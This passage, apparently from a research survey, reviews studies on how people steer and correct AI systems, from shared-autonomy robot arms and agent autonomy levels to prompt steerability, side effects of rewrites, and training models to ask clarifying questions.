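Here $h_j$ is the person's $j$-th input and $x_j$ is the arm's position at that moment. The model assumes that people mostly push towards their goal, with some error. Suppose the glass and the bottle start out equally likely, and each push is three times as likely if the goal is the glass than if it is the bottle. The probability that the goal is the glass is then 75% after one push, 90% after two and 96% after three.

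The software still has to decide what to do at 75%. It could act on the likeliest goal and head for the glass. Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, average over the goals instead:

$$Q(b,u,a) = \mathbb{E}_{g\sim b}\left[\,Q_g(x,u,a)\,\right]$$

$Q_g(x,u,a)$ is the total cost if the robot takes action $a$ from position $x$, given the person's input $u$, and the goal turns out to be $g$. The belief $b$ holds the current probability of each goal. In an invented example where cost is measured in time, the glass is ahead on the left and the bottle is ahead on the right. Moving straight ahead gives a total time of 11 seconds for either object. Turning towards the glass gives 10 seconds if the person wants the glass and 14 if they want the bottle. If the glass has a probability of 60%, turning would take 11.6 seconds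 on average, so the arm goes straight ahead, which helps with both goals, whereas software that acted on its best guess would turn. At 80%, the average for turning falls to 10.8 seconds, so the arm turns.

This method, hindsight optimization, makes the problem manageable by assuming that all uncertainty about the goal will disappear after the next step. As a result, the robot assigns no value to a movement whose only use would be to reveal what the person wants.

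Assistance games describe the problem without this shortcut. A person and an assistant act in the same situation and try to maximise the same reward, but the assistant doesn't know at the start what earns it. In principle, this gives the assistant a reason to wait, watch or ask when it is unsure. The difficulty is the number of possible goals. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), earlier work used small grid worlds with about ten or fewer possible goals, such as collecting lemons. *AssistanceZero* uses an environment with about $10^{400}$ possible goals. Even if each of the person's actions ruled out half of the remaining goals, the assistant would need to see more than 1,300 actions to find the right one. It therefore has to start helping long before it knows the goal, by taking steps that suit many of the goals still possible.

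A wrong guess can be worse than no guess. Many systems raise $\alpha$ as they become more confident about the goal, so the person has the least control when the system is confident but wrong. Suppose such a system is confident that the person wants the bottle, sets $\alpha$ to 0.9 and moves towards it at full speed. The person, who wants the glass, pushes the opposite way as hard as they can. The arm still moves towards the bottle at 80% of full speed, because $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$. Under agreement weighting, the same push would turn the arm around almost at once.

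The software can limit the damage by treating the user's contrary pushes as evidence and lowering its confidence. Farhadi and colleagues prove, under certain assumptions about how useful help is, that the best amount of help falls as uncertainty about the goal rises. The best amount is higher in tighter surroundings, such as when obstacles are close. They also show that acting on a single best guess works less well the more the goals differ in how much help they need. In tests with high uncertainty about the goal, their system finished 23% faster than systems that first infer a goal and then separately decide how much to help.

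These results don't protect a user from a system that is confident and wrong, since its uncertainty is low. This could easily happen if the person wants something that isn't on the system's list of goals. The probabilities of the listed goals still have to add up to 100%, so the system may rate one object as very likely simply because it is nearest to where the person is pushing.

### Better paths, less feeling of control

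Even correct help can weaken a person's sense of agency, the experience of causing what happens. To study this, Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, asked 24 people to guide a robot arm to objects with a joystick while the software combined its own commands with theirs. According to one influential theory, people compare the result they expected from an action with what occurs, and feel less in control when the two differ.

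For part of the experiment, the researchers varied $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 without telling participants its value. After a grasp, participants rated, among other things, whether the arm moved as if it was "obeying my will". As $\alpha$ rose, their sense of agency fell and the arm took shorter paths. Across the trials, agency scores and path length were positively correlated (0.52). In some trials with a high $\alpha$, though, the arm took a nearly direct path and the participant's agency score stayed above neutral.

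The software in this experiment did not have to guess which object to approach. The person set the speed, and the arm stopped whenever they released the joystick. Participants still felt less in control, even though the robot changed only the direction of movement towards a shared goal. They were fairly sensitive to these changes, and most could tell two grasps apart when $\alpha$ differed by 0.2, but not when it differed by 0.1.

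Collier and colleagues also gave participants a dial to set $\alpha$ themselves. In 54% of trials the average setting was at or near 0.5, in 20% it was near 1, and in 5% it was 0. This is weak evidence that people like an even split, because the dial started at 0.5 and in two-thirds of trials the participant didn't touch it during the grasp.

Other studies suggest that some people will give up performance for control. Collier and colleagues describe a three-week study in which people with spinal cord injuries used either full robot autonomy or manual control. Autonomy took much less effort, but the people with manual control were more satisfied on average. Zhou and colleagues tested their system with a man with quadriplegia who was very experienced at controlling robots. On the real arm, shared control cut his task times by 15.5% without reducing his success, but he found it more work than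 manual control and ranked manual control first. He had received no training with the shared system. None of the 13 less experienced people who used the real arm ranked manual control first.

Feeling in control is a poor measure of actual influence, as shown by the cart player who felt powerless but had the best score. The feeling may still determine whether people use a system, though. Someone who depends on a robot arm every day may stop using it if it never seems to do what they intended, even if its paths are direct.

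### Dividing the decisions in a long task

Averaging two commands works only if a command halfway between them is useful. Zhou and colleagues could average movements but not the state of the gripper, because a half-open gripper is no compromise between holding a cup and letting it go. They gave control of the gripper to one side at a time. When the person opened or closed the real gripper, the policy couldn't change it back for five seconds. Most of an inbox agent's actions can't be averaged either. The agent might try to delete a message that the translator wants to keep, so they have to divide such decisions between them.

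The oldest well-known scheme for this is a ten-level scale that, as *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) recounts, Sheridan and Verplank devised for controlling undersea robots from a distance. It runs from a computer that offers no help to one that decides everything and ignores the person. A single scale suggests that every increase in automation must reduce human control. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, asked instead which functions to automate and how far. They distinguish four:

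- acquiring information
- analysing it
- choosing an action
- carrying the action out

Each can have its own level of automation. The translator could let the agent read and sort all 4,000 messages, have it suggest which ones to delete, and do the deleting herself. This arrangement has no single place on the ten-level scale. Parasuraman and colleagues also warned that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". Instead of reading her mail as she used to, the translator checks lists the agent has made, and she may be worse at this new job.

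For current agents, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, distinguish five levels of autonomy and name each after the user's role:

| Level | User's role | Who plans and acts | How the user changes the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user leads, and the agent helps on request | Does it directly |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and carry out tasks | Edits the plan or takes over a task |
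| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for advice and preferences | Comments, requests changes or pauses the agent |
| 4 | Approver | The agent leads and stops only in specified risky situations | Gives or withholds approval |
| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything | Can only monitor |

Feng and colleagues argue that developers choose an agent's level of autonomy, and that a more capable agent doesn't have to be more autonomous. They show this with one agent that has the same tools and the same request at each level, which is to help the user understand the economic impact of generative AI. A user acting as an operator finds reports and data while the agent suggests search terms and summarises pages. A collaborator edits the agent's plan and might keep the data analysis for themselves. A consultant can ask the agent to drop the data analysis, and the agent writes a new plan.

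Collaborators can steer more precisely than consultants because they edit the plan themselves. A collaborator who deletes a step knows it is gone, but a consultant who asks for its removal relies on a language model to interpret the request and rewrite the plan, and the model may change something else as well.

Autonomy also differs from the power to act. Feng and colleagues describe a highly autonomous agent that runs all day without supervision but can do very little because its only tool is a calculator. Another agent with many tools may ask for feedback at every turn. Both properties affect how much damage an unnoticed error can do, so the level of autonomy alone is an incomplete guide to risk.

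A single level of autonomy may not suit a whole job. *Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 106 papers and recommends that autonomy change with the phase of a task and its risk. One study in the review supports having the agent lead when introducing goals and the person lead during later revisions. Another found that people trusted agents less when the agents had more autonomy in morally significant decisions. The agent might sort the inbox on its own, suggest rules for old newsletters, and ask for approval before permanently deleting anything.

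The levels describe what a design allows people to do. A user in the approver role who approves everything without reading it is in practice close to an observer, so experiments are needed to find out what people do with the control they get.

### When people can correct the plan

He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, gave 248 people an agent that first wrote a numbered plan and then carried it out step by step. Some participants could edit the plan, some could correct each action before it ran, some could do both, and the rest could do neither. Everyone worked on the same six tasks in a simulated environment. The agent's original plans had flaws in three of the tasks and were correct in the other three. This is how often each group ended up with the correct result:

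| Task | Original plan | No involvement | Plan only | Actions only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency exchanges | flawed | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Credit card payment | flawed | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
| Television repair | flawed | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
| Weekday alarms | correct | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Return flight | correct | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
| Trip to Japan | correct | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
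| Average | | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

The averages hardly differ, and the differences between them weren't statistically significant. Involvement helped in some places and did harm in others.

In the currency task, the plan put both exchanges into one step. The agent turned each step into exactly one action, so it made only one exchange. Participants who could edit the plan could fix this by splitting the step. The tutorial had explained the rule, and applying it took only a very simple functional understanding, yet few people did so. Participants who could only correct actions could not add the missing one, even if they noticed the error, because the plan was fixed once execution began.

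In the Japan task, the plan was fine, but the agent later tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Editing the plan couldn't prevent this, but checking the agent's actions raised success from 6% to 23%. Most people still let the wrong itinerary through. In the alarm task, the plan was already correct, and people who could edit it made it worse.

Of the 121 participants who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one, but they had difficulty knowing when a change was needed. When He and colleagues asked participants whether they trusted each plan to lead to the correct result, between 75% and 97% of each group rightly trusted the correct plans, but only between 3% and 27% rightly distrusted the flawed ones. Being involved didn't improve their judgement overall, and it increased their mental workload and lowered their confidence. The flawed plans were neatly organised and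 covered most of the request, and at a glance they looked like the good ones.

The success rates are out of date. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which got about a third of the tasks wrong even with a perfect plan, and current agents are far more capable. With a better agent, more plans will be right from the start, so edits will have fewer plans to improve and more to spoil. The participants were also carrying out requests someone else had written. A person booking their own trip to Japan would probably be quicker to notice the wrong itinerary, because they know what they want. But the problem of plausible mistakes isn't specific to older models.

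One participant suggested it would be better to plan, test, observe, and then return to the plan. This would restore the feedback that the experiment's fixed order had cut off.

### Editing a plan together with a language model

AMBIPOM is a system built around that kind of back and forth. Another team, He, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System*, designed it for jobs that several specialised agents carry out together. It displays the plan as a graph. Each box is a subtask for one agent, such as a web search or a calculation, and arrows show which results feed into which later steps. Users can run one box at a time, look at its output and then change the plan. They have several ways of doing so:

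- They can edit boxes and arrows by hand, with no language model involved.
- They can describe a change in words and have the language model rewrite the whole plan.
- They can select part of the plan and have the model rewrite only that part.
- They can merge several boxes into one or split a box in two, by hand or with the model's help.

Thirteen people from an industry research lab used both the full system and a basic version that allowed only hand edits and whole-plan rewriting. They answered four questions with each, starting from plans that could contain errors. For one question, they had to find the average number of chapters in the Harry Potter books.

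The extra tools didn't improve the results. Participants reached a correct answer in 37 of 52 tasks (71.2%) with the basic version and 33 of 52 (63.5%) with the full one. That gap is too small to show that the extra tools did harm. Tasks took a little over eight minutes with either version. Participants did find structural editing less mentally demanding with the full version, rating the effort at 3.9 out of 7, compared with 4.4 for the basic one.

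Participants switched between the tools depending on how much work they wanted to do and how much they feared a bad rewrite. Editing by hand took a lot of work but made the changes they intended. Having the model rewrite the whole plan was easy but felt like rolling dice. Many liked the model's help with merging and splitting as a compromise between the two. Participants commonly described a broad change in words, fixed the details by hand and ran the plan again.

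Users examined intermediate results carefully early in the session, but as they tired and came to trust the model's help more, they accepted outputs that merely looked plausible. They did this even though they used language models frequently and said they usually verify the output. Tools that make changes easier may therefore just move the work from writing the plan to checking it, and people check less as time passes.

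A separate test without users shows why limiting a rewrite to part of the plan can make a repair less likely to work. The researchers damaged correct plans in known ways and gave the language model written instructions for repairing them. Rewriting only the selected part prevented side effects in the rest of the plan, but it also prevented changes there that the repair needed. On mathematics problems, the repaired plans led to the correct answer 84% of the time when the model rewrote the whole plan and 54.5% of the time when it rewrote only the selected part.

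The gap between partial and whole-plan rewriting depended on the repair. Partial rewriting was slightly better at changing the description of one step, with a success rate of 90% against 86% for whole-plan rewriting. It was much worse at adding a missing step, which has to connect properly with the steps around it, succeeding 12.8% of the time against 86%. Showing the model the whole plan while it rewrote one part raised its success at adding a step to 37.8%. A user who wants to protect the rest of a plan can therefore use a partial rewrite for a local change, but may need to rewrite the whole plan and check for side effects when the change affects how the steps fit together.

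The test conditions favoured whole-plan rewriting because each message described the required repair and gave the numbers of the steps to change. A user has to find the fault first, then describe the repair in words the model will interpret correctly.

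## Telling the system what is wanted

Users have to tell the system what they want before there is any plan to repair, and they have often only partly worked out their goal. The instruction leaves out some of that goal, and the model may then miss part of what the instruction includes. Researchers have measured how much is lost across both steps for images and short texts, and some now train models to ask for missing details.

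### From a goal to a prompt

In the 1980s, the cognitive scientist Donald Norman described using a computer as a cycle of seven stages. A person sets a goal, forms an intention, chooses a sequence of actions and carries it out, then perceives what the system has done, interprets it and compares it with the goal. Norman and his colleagues named two places where people get stuck. The gulf of execution is the gap between what a person intends and the actions the system offers, as when someone wants a table of contents but can't find the menu for it. The gulf of evaluation is the gap between what the system displays and what the person can understand of it.

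A language model seems to close most of the gulf of execution, because the user can just type a request for a table of contents. Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning*, argue that the difficulty then moves to forming the intention, a stage that designers of older software could mostly take for granted. The menus of a word processor list what it can do, and the Bold button has one effect. An empty text box accepts anything. They call the distance between a person's first intention and a prompt that will work the gulf of envisioning, and they divide it into three gaps:

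- The capability gap: the user doesn't know what task to set, given what the model can do.
- The instruction gap: the user doesn't know how to put the task to the model.
- The intentionality gap: the user doesn't know what output to expect, or what a good one would look like.

Their example is the prompt "Write a toast for Taylor". The person typing it may know that Taylor is a close friend who is retiring and plays golf, and that the party would enjoy a joke or two, but none of this is in the prompt. The person may also never have thought about length until a three-page speech appears. Even a model that followed instructions perfectly could get the length wrong, because the prompt doesn't mention it.

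Subramonyam and colleagues worked from theories of how people plan and write, and didn't measure how much each of the three gaps hinders users. Later experiments have measured the overall effect, but not how much each gap contributes to it.

### Two reasons for a disappointing result

When someone asks an image generator for a picture and gets a poor one, there are two possible reasons. The model may be unable to make a better picture, or it may be able to make one that the user failed to get. Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, separate the two. Let $r$ be a score for how well a result serves the user's goal. The best result imaginable scores $r_{\text{ideal}}$, the best one the model can make scores $r_{\text{model}}$, and the one the user ends up with scores $r_{\text{user}}$. Then

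$$r_{\text{ideal}} - r_{\text{user}} = \underbrace{(r_{\text{ideal}} - r_{\text{model}})}_{\text{producibility gap}} + \underbrace{(r_{\text{model}} - r_{\text{user}})}_{\text{steerability gap}}$$

Suppose the ideal picture for a conference slide would score 10, the best picture the model can make scores 9, and the user gets a 5. The producibility gap is 1 and the steerability gap is 4. If users steered no better, a model that could draw anything would recover at most one of the five missing points. Many image benchmarks measure only the quality and variety of what a model can make, so a model could improve on them without giving users more of what they want.

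A small steerability gap isn't enough either. A model that always produced the same picture would have no steerability gap, because nobody could get a better picture from it, but few people would want that picture. "What the model can make" also means everything it could ever generate, which is broader than the reachable set Cheng and colleagues estimated for particular prompts and openings.

### Copying a picture the model has already made

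The steerability gap is hard to measure because researchers rarely know exactly what a user wants or what the model's best attempt at it would be. Vafa and colleagues avoided both problems by using the model's own output as the goal. They gave an image model a caption and showed the resulting picture to a participant, who had five attempts to reproduce it by prompting the same model. Because the model had already made the picture, the producibility gap was zero, and any difference between the picture and the participant's attempts was a steerability gap.

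The study covered ten models, 277 participants and 554 goal images. Other people then rated the attempts, imagining that they had wanted the goal image and received the attempt instead. They were unsatisfied with 60% of the attempts and very satisfied with 10%. More attempts helped a little. The fifth attempt was closer to the goal than the first 62% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. This figure ranged from 51% for Stable Diffusion 3 Large to 74% for Photon Flash.

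The mismatch often came from how the model responded to the prompt. Raters compared each participant's first prompt with the goal image and with the picture the model generated from that prompt. In 54% of cases, they judged that the prompt described the goal image better. The share was 62% for the last prompts.

Some of the improvement over five attempts probably came from just having five attempts. To estimate how much, the researchers gave GPT-4o a participant's first prompt and had it write more detailed variations, without access to the goal image or to any picture the prompt had produced. With the same number of rewrites as the participants, this blind method achieved 52% of their improvement, and with 20 rewrites it achieved 87%. Improvement here means the difference between the first picture and the best one. The result suggests that participants learned rather little about how to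 steer the model. Users would still need to look at the pictures to do nearly as well, because a program that could see the goal image picked the blind method's best picture, and in ordinary work the user has to make that choice.

The task is also harder than ordinary use. An image generator starts from random noise set by a number called the seed, and the same prompt gives a different picture when the seed changes. Even the original caption would usually not have reproduced the goal image exactly. When Vafa and colleagues limited one model to the seed behind the goal image, participants came closer to the goal, even though the model could then make fewer pictures. In ordinary use, someone who needs a picture for a slide would also accept many different ones. For both reasons, 60% probably overestimates how often users of these models were disappointed.

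The ten models date from 2022 to 2024, and image models have improved a great deal since. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) used a newer one, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Image, and had 76 people try to match photographs. They could see the photograph throughout, and half of their first prompts were at least 74 words long, but they still left out details that a few good questions could recover. Better models therefore don't seem to have solved the user's side of the problem. It is harder to say whether the steerability gap has shrunk, because the model might not have been able to reproduce the photographs, and nobody rated how satisfied they would be with the results.

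Vafa and colleagues ran a smaller version of their test with language models. Sixty-two people saw a news headline and a version the model had rewritten in a particular style, then tried to get the model to produce that version again. Raters were very satisfied with 17% of the results. The last attempt was closer to the goal than the first only 47% of the time, which is no better than chance. This rate ranged from 40% for GPT-4o to 59% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet across the five models, all of which are now old. Participants couldn't use any word from the goal headline unless it was in the original. This rule stopped them from dictating the answer, but it also removed the most natural way to ask for a particular phrase, so these models probably did better in everyday use.

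### Choosing instead of describing

People can often recognise a picture they want without being able to describe it. Vafa and colleagues therefore built an interface in which the user writes only one prompt. In each round after that, the interface shows two variations of the current picture, and the user picks one or keeps the current picture.

The size of the variations matters, since big changes are useful early on and small ones near the end. The researchers trained a policy to set the size, based on the round and on whether the user had just accepted a suggestion. It learned from a simulated user that always picked the picture closest to the goal. They then had 500 people try to reproduce goal images with Stable Diffusion 1.4, a small, older model whose insides they could adjust. A program scored the similarity between each picture and the goal:

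| Method | Average gain, general images | Last picture closer than first | Average gain, tile patterns | Last picture closer than first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the prompt | 0.025 | 54.7% | 0.029 | 56.2% |
| Choosing, random variations | 0.040 | 62.0% | 0.053 | 66.8% |
| Choosing, trained variations | 0.053 | 74.2% | 0.072 | 70.7% |

Choosing among trained variations more than doubled the average gain for both kinds of image. Random variations beat rewriting by a margin small enough that it could be due to chance, so the evidence supports only the combination of choice and training. The simulated user had also judged images with the same scoring program during training, which may have favoured the trained version. Still, participants improved more without any further writing, even though the model hadn't become any better at following prompts.

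### The wrong amount and the wrong thing

A single rating of how close the output is to what the user wanted doesn't show what kind of mistake the model made. If the translator asks for a more formal letter, the model might make it too formal, or it might get the formality right but, as a side effect, make the letter harder to read.

Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2026), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, measure the two mistakes separately. They treat a text as a point in a "goal-space", where each axis is a measurable property on a scale from 0 to 1. The request is a movement from the original text to a target. The steering error is the distance between the target and the text the model actually writes, and they split it into two parts:

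$$\text{miscalibration} = \frac{\text{error along the requested direction}}{\text{size of the requested change}}$$

$$\text{orthogonality} = \frac{\text{error at right angles to that direction}}{\text{size of the actual change}}$$

Orthogonality is their measure of side effects. Suppose the translator's letter has a formality of 0.3 and a reading difficulty of 0.4, and she wants to raise the formality to 0.7 without changing the difficulty. The model's version has a formality of 0.6 and a difficulty of 0.7.

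- The result is 0.1 short on formality and 0.3 too high on difficulty, so the steering error is $\sqrt{0.1^2+0.3^2} \approx 0.32$.
- She requested a change of 0.4 and the result fell 0.1 short, so miscalibration is $0.1/0.4 = 0.25$.
- The letter moved by 0.3 on both axes, a total distance of about 0.42, so orthogonality is $0.3/0.42 \approx 0.71$.

Orthogonality depends only on the angle between the change the translator wanted and the change she got. It is 0 if the text moves exactly in the requested direction and 1 if it moves at right angles to it. Her letter moved at 45° to the requested direction.

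In their main test, Chang and colleagues used four properties that simple rules can measure: reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. They set 32 goals for each of 64 texts, which ranged from news reports to Reddit posts. Each goal was to change three of the properties. The prompts were plain requests, such as to make a text slightly more formal or much longer.

Median steering error was 0.452 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.429 for GPT-4.1. Picking targets at random would give 0.770. Larger models came closer to the requested amount of change, with median miscalibration falling from 0.667 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.455 for Llama 3.1 70B. Side effects hardly improved with size. Llama 3.3 70B did best on this measure, but its median orthogonality was still 0.718, an angle of about 46°, so the translator's invented letter is typical of its results. Chang and colleagues found severe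 side effects in every model family they tested, including DeepSeek, Qwen3 and OpenAI's early reasoning models.

One cause is that the models tie properties together. When prompted only to make a text harder, Llama 3.3 70B usually made it more formal as well. Its steering error was therefore higher when a request moved difficulty and formality in opposite directions (0.535), as when a translator wants a formal letter in easy words, than when it moved them in the same direction (0.404). English alone doesn't explain the link. Difficulty is measured from the length of words and sentences, while formality is measured from the mix of nouns, pronouns, adverbs and so on. A small analysis of Llama 3.1 8B also found correlations in the rewrites that the original texts and the instructions didn't explain.

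Better prompts didn't solve the problem. The researchers tried explaining how to make the change, having the model explain its edits, and telling it not to change anything else. More specific instructions could reduce miscalibration, but side effects remained severe. Sampling many answers and keeping the best one worked better. The best of four samples from the small Llama 3.1 8B had a lower steering error than a single answer from GPT-4.1. The model could therefore produce better rewrites but rarely did, which makes this largely a steerability gap in the sense of Vafa and colleagues. But sampling takes a lot of extra computation, since doubling the number of samples lowered the median error by at most 0.031. Someone also has to find the best sample, which the measuring program did in the experiment.

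### What training fixed, and what it left

The next step was to train the model to produce the good rewrites more often. Chang and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many answers and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on a simpler version of the task with only two properties, reading difficulty and formality, and one requested change at a time. These are averages over 1,024 new requests:

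| | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Before training, best of 128 answers | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Trained to reduce the whole error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |
| Trained to reduce miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Trained to reduce side effects only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |

Training on the whole error cut it by more than half, and nearly all of the gain was in the amount of change. Before training, miscalibration was close to 1, the score of a model that changes nothing. The untrained model had copied the original text in 13% of cases, which avoids every side effect but doesn't make the change the user asked for. The trained model stopped copying, so its orthogonality of 0.160 is better than it looks next to the untrained model's 0.147, though it still isn't an improvement. The last two rows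 show that training has to target both mistakes, because reducing one alone made the other worse.

Chang and colleagues also report that the trained model controls the two properties more independently. The gap in side effects (measured as orthogonality, where lower is better) between requests that follow the usual link and requests that go against it shrank from 0.114 to 0.005. But the gap closed mainly because the score for the easier requests, which follow the link, worsened from 0.216 to 0.322, perhaps again because the model no longer copied. The score for the harder requests improved only from 0.330 to 0.317.

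Individual rewrites show what the model learned. When told to make a news story less formal, the trained model changed "thrust into the limelight" to "totally getting roasted" and scattered filler words through the text. The formality score dropped as requested, but average sentence length grew from 23 to 33 words and the reading difficulty rose by almost three school grades. When told to make a Reddit post more formal and easier to read, the model did both by using longer words in shorter sentences. It also added a detail about someone finishing high school that wasn't in the original sentence. None of the measured properties covers accuracy, so the scores didn't reflect this addition, though a translator would care more about it than about the reading grade.

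All these models are from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may well have fewer side effects. The method would still apply to them, as long as its users choose properties that matter for the job.

### When a question is worth asking

Prompts, menus of pictures and better training all leave some of the user's goal unstated. Another approach is for the system to ask when the answer is worth the interruption, as Horvitz recommended. M R and colleagues put the worth of a question into a formula. Let $U(y)$ be the value to the user of an outcome $y$. Then

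$$V(\text{question}) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{answer}}\Big[\max_y \mathbb{E}[U(y)\mid \text{answer}]\Big] - \max_y \mathbb{E}[U(y)]$$

The value of a question is the expected value of the best action after hearing the answer, minus the expected value of the best action without it. Suppose the inbox agent estimates a 70% chance that the translator wants her association's bulletin gone. Permanently deleting it is worth 1 if she does and −8 if she doesn't, and leaving it alone is worth 0. Deleting without asking averages $0.7 \times 1 - 0.3 \times 8 = -1.7$, so without an answer the agent should leave the bulletin alone, for a value of 0. If it asks first, it can delete the bulletin only in the 70% of cases where she says yes, which averages 0.7. The question is therefore worth 0.7, before counting her time.

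Now suppose the agent can archive the bulletin, so that a mistake loses only 0.5. Archiving without asking averages $0.7 - 0.15 = 0.55$, so asking adds just 0.15. If the trouble of answering outweighs that gain, the agent should archive without asking. A question has no value if its answer would not change what the agent does.

### Training models to ask

Language models have often guessed what a user wanted when asking would have been more useful. In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) attribute this to how developers usually train models, which is to score each reply by itself. A full answer based on guesses then tends to look more helpful than a question. In one of their examples, a user wanted a program that splits a text file into words. An ordinary model wrote the program at once and made it discard common words, which the user hadn't requested. The CollabLLM model first asked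 about the user's preferences and then got the program right.

Wu and colleagues trained CollabLLM, a version of Llama 3.1 8B, by scoring each possible reply on how the conversation turns out. A second language model plays the user and continues the conversation for a few turns after the reply. The score rises with the quality of the finished work and with how engaging a third model judges the conversation to be, and falls with the amount of text. A question can therefore earn a high score if it leads to a better result later.

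In the user study, 201 people wrote a blog post, a personal statement or a piece of creative writing with one of three assistants. Compared with the original Llama model, CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time spent by 10.4%. Instructing the original model to ask questions worked less well, and people complained that it kept asking the same ones. One CollabLLM user praised it for "making you think of things you never thought of", though another had to repeat information. Everyone had to stay for at least eight turns, which favors an assistant that asks questions. People who could leave after the first draft might have rated CollabLLM differently.

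Training also made the model ask for clarification when it didn't need to. On a separate set of questions, CollabLLM asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, compared with 15% for GPT-4o. But it directly answered only 72% of the clear ones, while GPT-4o directly answered 96%. CollabLLM could be more annoying than GPT-4o for a user whose requests are mostly clear.

M R and colleagues trained an assistant, built on Qwen3-8B, to choose what to ask. They started from detailed descriptions of photographs, hid between 1 and 15 details, and had a language model turn the rest into a natural request. One request mentioned a yellow caution sign but not the black horse and buggy on it. The assistant could ask a simulated user as many questions as there were hidden details. The simulated user had the full description but revealed only what the assistant asked about. The reward was the share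 of hidden details that appeared in the final description.

With the same number of questions, the trained assistant recovered 78% of the hidden details and the untrained one 28%. When neither could ask anything, both recovered around 14%, so training had improved the questions rather than the guesses. When the trained assistant could decide when to stop, it asked too few questions and recovered fewer details.

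In the study with 76 people, participants decided when to stop. Each of them did three rounds with the trained assistant and three with the untrained one, for 456 rounds in total:

| Average per round | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Words in the conversation | 195 | 267 |
| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Gain in similarity to the photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

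People answered fewer questions and finished sooner, and their pictures improved more. The questions and answers were longer, so the extra reading and writing offset some of the benefit of having fewer questions. A program computes the similarity score, and it's hard to tell whether a gain of this size would matter to viewers.

The user must also be able to answer the question. *Asking What Matters* (2026) trained a small model to ask about software tasks, rewarding questions that were relevant to success and answerable. The model matched GPT-5 while asking 41% fewer questions. The translator can say which newsletters she still reads, but probably not how the agent should handle her mail server's folder settings. The user's functional understanding and domain knowledge therefore limit what a system can learn by asking, however good its questions are.

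Participants in the photograph study always had the answer in front of them, but someone with a vague idea has nothing to look up. In *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation*, Wen, Hegemann and colleagues (2026) tested a system that helps such users by asking questions in pictures. A person who wants an app icon for a hiking club might choose between a mountain, a boot, a backpack and a trail, or type something else if none of them fits. The system picks the questions that should reduce its uncertainty the most. In a study of 128 people working on their own tasks, participants rated the system's final images as matching what they had in mind 19.8% better than images from ordinary prompting, with no increase in workload. The questions also helped some participants discover preferences that they couldn't have put into words at the start. Their goals were still forming as they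 answered, and the pictures they were offered may have influenced those goals.

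## Controls other than instructions

The person who needed a hiking-club icon only had to recognise a good picture, but each choice still gave the system information about the goal. Users can also change a system's behaviour without describing what they want, by editing the data it learns from, using a setting its developers built in during training, or adjusting the numbers inside a model while it runs.

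### Editing the data

A model trained on medical records also learns from the mistakes in them. Removing the faulty entries and retraining the model can change its predictions for every later patient. Bhattacharya, Stumpf and Verbert (2025), in *Importance of User Control in Data-Centric Steering for Healthcare Experts*, tested how well medical staff could improve a model in this way. The model predicted type 2 diabetes in women from blood glucose, blood pressure, age, number of pregnancies and a few other variables. Its training data contained far more patients without diabetes than with it, and many zeros. A nurse knows that zero is a valid number of pregnancies but not a valid blood pressure for a living patient.

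The 74 participants included doctors, nurses and paramedics, and all had experience with diabetic patients. Half steered the model by hand, choosing its variables and setting upper and lower limits for each. The other half used software that detected problems in the data and showed the effect of fixing them, so they only had to choose which corrections to apply. Everyone had ten minutes and could retrain the model as often as they liked.

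Steering by hand worked better. Of the participants who did so, 84% produced a more accurate model than the one they started with, compared with 67% of those who used the automatic corrections. Individual attempts by hand also succeeded more often, with an effectiveness score of 0.71 versus 0.51. Steering by hand took significantly more clicks, but not significantly more rounds of retraining.

The extra control had little effect on trust, which rose slightly in both groups by amounts that could be due to chance. Participants with more accurate models didn't trust them noticeably more either. Only the group that steered by hand improved significantly on a test of how well they understood the system. But the two groups' gains didn't differ significantly, so the study doesn't establish that steering by hand teaches people more.

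It is also unclear how much the participants' medical knowledge helped, because they could retrain the model repeatedly and keep whatever raised its accuracy. Laypeople might have done the same by trial and error, but the study did not include any. A change that raises overall accuracy can also make the model worse for some patients. For example, setting an upper age limit of 60 removes older patients from the training data, so the model might do worse for them. Bhattacharya and colleagues warn about this bias and recommend that such systems let users undo their changes and have colleagues approve them.

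### Settings built in during training

Retraining after every change is practical for a small prediction model but not for most agents. In *Controllable Complementarity*, McDonald and Gonzalez (2025) instead trained an agent once, with the controls already in place. They tested this method, which they call Behavior Shaping, in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, where a human chef and an AI chef share a kitchen. The chefs put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it.

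Reinforcement learning would normally reward the agent only for delivered dishes. Behavior Shaping adds a reward for each of three jobs:

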